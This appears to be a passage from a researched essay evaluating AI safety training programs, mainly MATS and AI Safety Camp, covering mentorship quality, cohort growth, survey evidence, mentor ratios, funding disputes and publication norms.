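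Two 2023 posts under LessWrong's MATS tag count against the strongest form of the charge, because they show that people connected with the program could publicly criticize the work of senior researchers, including one of its own mentors. *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* criticizes a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex for it to model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a MATS mentor, helped develop the theory. The other post criticizes the natural abstractions agenda, which one of the first MATS participants had summarized in 2021. But two posts can't show how often scholars publish such criticism, or how many wanted to and didn't.

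Another critic, who had ten years' experience as an engineer, argued in a 2023 open letter to the organizers that MATS was teaching the wrong skills, because practical machine-learning engineering was of little use for theoretical alignment work. One reader replied that engineers can run experiments quickly, which makes it harder for them to stay wrong. A MATS organizer said the program also prepared people for jobs in existing research teams. The critic conceded that a researcher on a team with a clear agenda needs less philosophy of science than one who works independently. Whether the training is good therefore depends partly on whether a scholar joins such a team or works independently.

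### Has growth lowered the standard?

Two years later Kidd was less sympathetic to the worry about dilution, arguing in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that it had held the field back. An influential memo had warned against mass recruitment in 2022, and the training programs had arrived late, while the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year. Kidd argued that programs like MATS could reject weak candidates, and that LessWrong's moderators could tighten their rules or give karma more influence over what readers see if weak posts crowded the site. Kidd also expected a larger field to do more good in total even if the average researcher was worse. Kidd acknowledged having an interest in this conclusion as a leader of MATS.

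LessWrong's experience supports only part of the argument. Its moderators did tighten the rules, but their workload still rose drastically, and they could not always agree whether a newcomer's experiment was legitimate.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, answered that filtering gets harder as a field grows, because people who think they deserve a place start working against the filter and the signals selectors rely on become less informative. He thought it obvious that the median MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

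Kidd disputed both claims, pointing out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores had all improved. Habryka replied that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the selection, and that ratings might have risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that this was basically right about the mentors, but considered it a strength. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what makes a good scholar. Kidd valued the ability to run experiments, while Habryka wanted people who cared deeply about the danger from AI and understood the strategic situation.

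Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly, because fewer people stood out in the later cohort. But they recalled that the earlier cohort had also included more very incompetent people.

A MATS mentor in the same discussion said that a large majority of the projects at the most recent poster session had seemed "shallow", though the mentor had only skimmed them. Three months is a short time for deep work, and scholars' careers benefit most from a project that others can easily recognize as an achievement. For the next cohort, the mentor had therefore picked people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

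### What scholars get from mentors

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 72% of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The mentors who were less valuable generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience.

The time mentors gave scholars varied a lot. In winter 2023–24, scholars reported a median of two hours of contact with a mentor per week and a mean of three, according to MATS. The median adds up to about 20 hours over the ten-week research phase. One scholar had a mentor who read updates daily, sent ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. Another worked remotely, met the mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week toward the end, and got almost no help with the project itself. For summer 2025, MATS promised every scholar at least one hour a week.

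One scholar in the Winter 2026 cohort described how such meetings can help. The scholar's team met its two mentors every Thursday for just under an hour to go through the week's experiments. Sometimes the scholar learned there that a full day's work could never have succeeded. The team spent about five of the twelve weeks looking for a good idea, while most teams took two weeks or less. Conversations with other scholars steered this one away from two projects that other researchers were already pursuing.

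MATS also employs research managers, who check in with scholars every week and keep mentors informed. In winter 2023–24, the median scholar estimated that this support had raised their output by 10%. Of the mentors who had worked with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could use more research experience, so the managers don't fully replace an expert.

### Why ratings and forecasts are weak evidence

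Participants can be satisfied with a mentor without producing better research. Only 8% of respondents to the alumni survey, about six people, told MATS that the program had made the quality of a publication "much higher". This figure probably understates the effect, because respondents could also choose "somewhat higher", and MATS did not publish how many did. The question hardly makes sense for a publication that would not have existed without the program.

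Self-reports have other weaknesses. Scholars can't observe what they would have written without a mentor, and those who enjoyed the program may remember more progress than they made. The winter 2023–24 scholars rated their improvement in research taste (their judgment about which questions to pursue) at 1.35 points out of 10, but a beginner may not be able to judge this well.

Mentors know more about research, but they are not neutral. MATS reported that in winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated (about 43) could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. The mentors had chosen these scholars and were supervising their projects, and a claim that someone "could achieve" a paper is hard to disprove. By the higher of MATS's two figures, only about 20 of the 36 scholars in the extension phase that followed had a peer-reviewed paper, and that figure is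 not limited to first authors or top conferences. Some papers may have come later.

In a better test, reviewers who don't know the authors would compare scholars' work with work by similar applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected. In winter 2023–24, MATS had ten alumni grade scholars' research plans, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. But the alumni didn't grade finished research or any plans from rejected applicants.

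### How many scholars each mentor has

MATS has fewer scholars per mentor than it used to. The table shows this ratio for four cohorts.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | 55 | 1.5 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | just over 50 | about 1.7 |

Some of the figures are approximate. MATS gave the number of mentors for winter 2023–24 as both 20 and 23, and the higher number would lower the ratio to 2.7. For winter 2024–25, the 80 scholars are the number MATS expected to accept, and the 55 mentors are a reader's count from its website.

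MATS distributes scholars unevenly among mentors. In winter 2024–25 there were fewer than two scholars per mentor on average, but according to MATS, the median scholar shared a mentor with two others. The figures differ partly because MATS counted people who mentored together as one mentor when calculating the median, and partly because large groups contain more of the scholars. If one mentor has five scholars and another has one, the average is three per mentor, but five of the six scholars are in a group of five.

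The ratio also doesn't measure how much attention scholars get. Two mentors who share a scholar may both attend the same weekly meeting, and a busy mentor with one scholar may offer less time than a dedicated mentor with four. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking on another scholar would slow their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other scholars.

By winter 2024–25, MATS had more willing mentors than it could use. That season, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, almost three times as many as MATS had places for. Twelve advisors rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, and some between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It initially kept the advisors' names private so that they could be frank. One commenter objected that outsiders could not check the process without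 names, and MATS later published some of them. The advisors judged applicants' research and experience, which may not predict how much time a mentor will give.

### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's funding

AI Safety Camp relies much less on established mentors, and in 2024 this led to a debate over whether it deserved funding. In January, the organizers Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were running the ninth edition, with 130 participants and 26 projects, without funds and could not afford to do so again.

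Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, suspected that funders might have had a good reason to turn down AI Safety Camp. MATS had become more prestigious and probably attracted the best people. Only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop, though the previous edition alone had 52 participants by Kwa's count. Since a few researchers have most of the impact in a field, Kwa wanted to know the total value of alumni's research, not how many alumni became researchers.

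Linsefors replied that the camp was mainly a way for beginners to learn, and that the papers from its projects did not include what participants published afterward. MATS could take only a few people, and its selection could not be perfect. The camp had a lower bar by design, and some of its participants later got into MATS. Its project leads had to write a workable plan and take an active part in the project, which was easier than being a general mentor.

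Ellen objected to counting only peer-reviewed papers, arguing that the camp did not aim for prestigious venues and that much of the field's most valued work had first appeared elsewhere. Ellen asked critics to include posts on LessWrong and the Forum, pointed to a list of about 50 outputs, and invited people to read some of them.

Kwa assessed a single AI Safety Camp post, which cited Kwa's own work. It seemed to Kwa a bit lower in quality and volume than a post that had taken Kwa nine weeks of full-time work, even though the camp team had spent an estimated 24 person-weeks on theirs. A member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15 and pointed out that they were beginners working part-time, who had spent much of that time learning.

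Habryka had evaluated AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and recommended against a grant. Habryka felt positive about the fund's past grants to the camp, but found the newer project leads much worse and was excited about only a small fraction of the teams. Habryka was judging the people and their plans, before the teams had done any research.

Alumni mostly defended the camp. Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both programs, thought the camp had less impact and lower-quality projects than MATS, but was "probably about ~50x cheaper". Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp, and guessed that MATS spent around $50,000 per participant. Those numbers would make the camp about 17 to 83 times cheaper. Hobbhahn's figure was also a guess, and cost per participant doesn't measure what a funder gets for the money.

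### What Arb Research found

The organizers had commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, for $10,000. Holton and Yagudin estimated how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 replies, from about 10% of all participants. To reduce the bias from who chose to reply, they also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth to sixth editions.

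Not counting camp projects and follow-up work, 21 of those 101 people had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be only 1.6%.

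Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Assuming 100 participants a year and a yearly budget between $60,000 and $300,000, they estimated a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, within a wider range of $6,000 to $60,000. At the 1.6% rate, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

Nobody knows how many of the eight would have entered the field anyway, because they were already interested enough to apply and the study had no comparison group. Arb also disclosed conflicts of interest. Its directors were alumni of the camp, and the organizers could comment on a draft. Holton, who led the investigation, had no such connection and had expected to find almost no real career changes.

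The assessment does not answer Kwa's main question, because Holton and Yagudin counted publications instead of judging the quality of the research, which they considered too difficult. Their cost estimate is also hard to compare with one for MATS. Kidd commented that MATS mostly tries to speed up people who might enter the field anyway, so counting the people who joined because of the program would miss much of what it does.

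AI Safety Camp survived and later reported that its projects had gone on to receive $1.4 million in total. These grants show that some funders saw promise in the projects, but they don't show how the research turned out.

### Should a forum post be a scholar's main output?

Karma, promotion and peer review measure different things. Karma reflects how many readers saw a post and how much they liked it, so an essay about Go players can outscore all the research under the MATS tag. Promotion may reflect the judgment of only one member or administrator. Peer review requires a few people to read the work and judge it. Kwa considered this a basic check that research is new, clearly explained and above a minimum standard. Ellen objected that conferences do not select for relevance to preventing a catastrophe.

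Posts suit a short program because scholars can publish them within days and get criticism while they still have time to use it. The maze team rechecked its statistics after a reader's warning. Scholars can also post a strange, unexplained result, like *SolidGoldMagikarp*, or a long critique of someone else's theory. If every scholar had to produce a conference paper, more might choose the safe, shallow projects that the mentor complained about at the poster session.

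But a scholar who publishes only a post may never get a careful reader, and may have trouble finding a job. At the end of the Winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of scholars told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. Writing a paper can also improve the research. The recontextualization team's paper left out the deception experiment that had turned out to be misleading in the post. For experimental work, it is usually best to post early and then write the paper during the extension phase. A critique like the review of infra-Bayesianism would probably be hard to get into a machine-learning conference, and the people best able to answer it already read the Forum.
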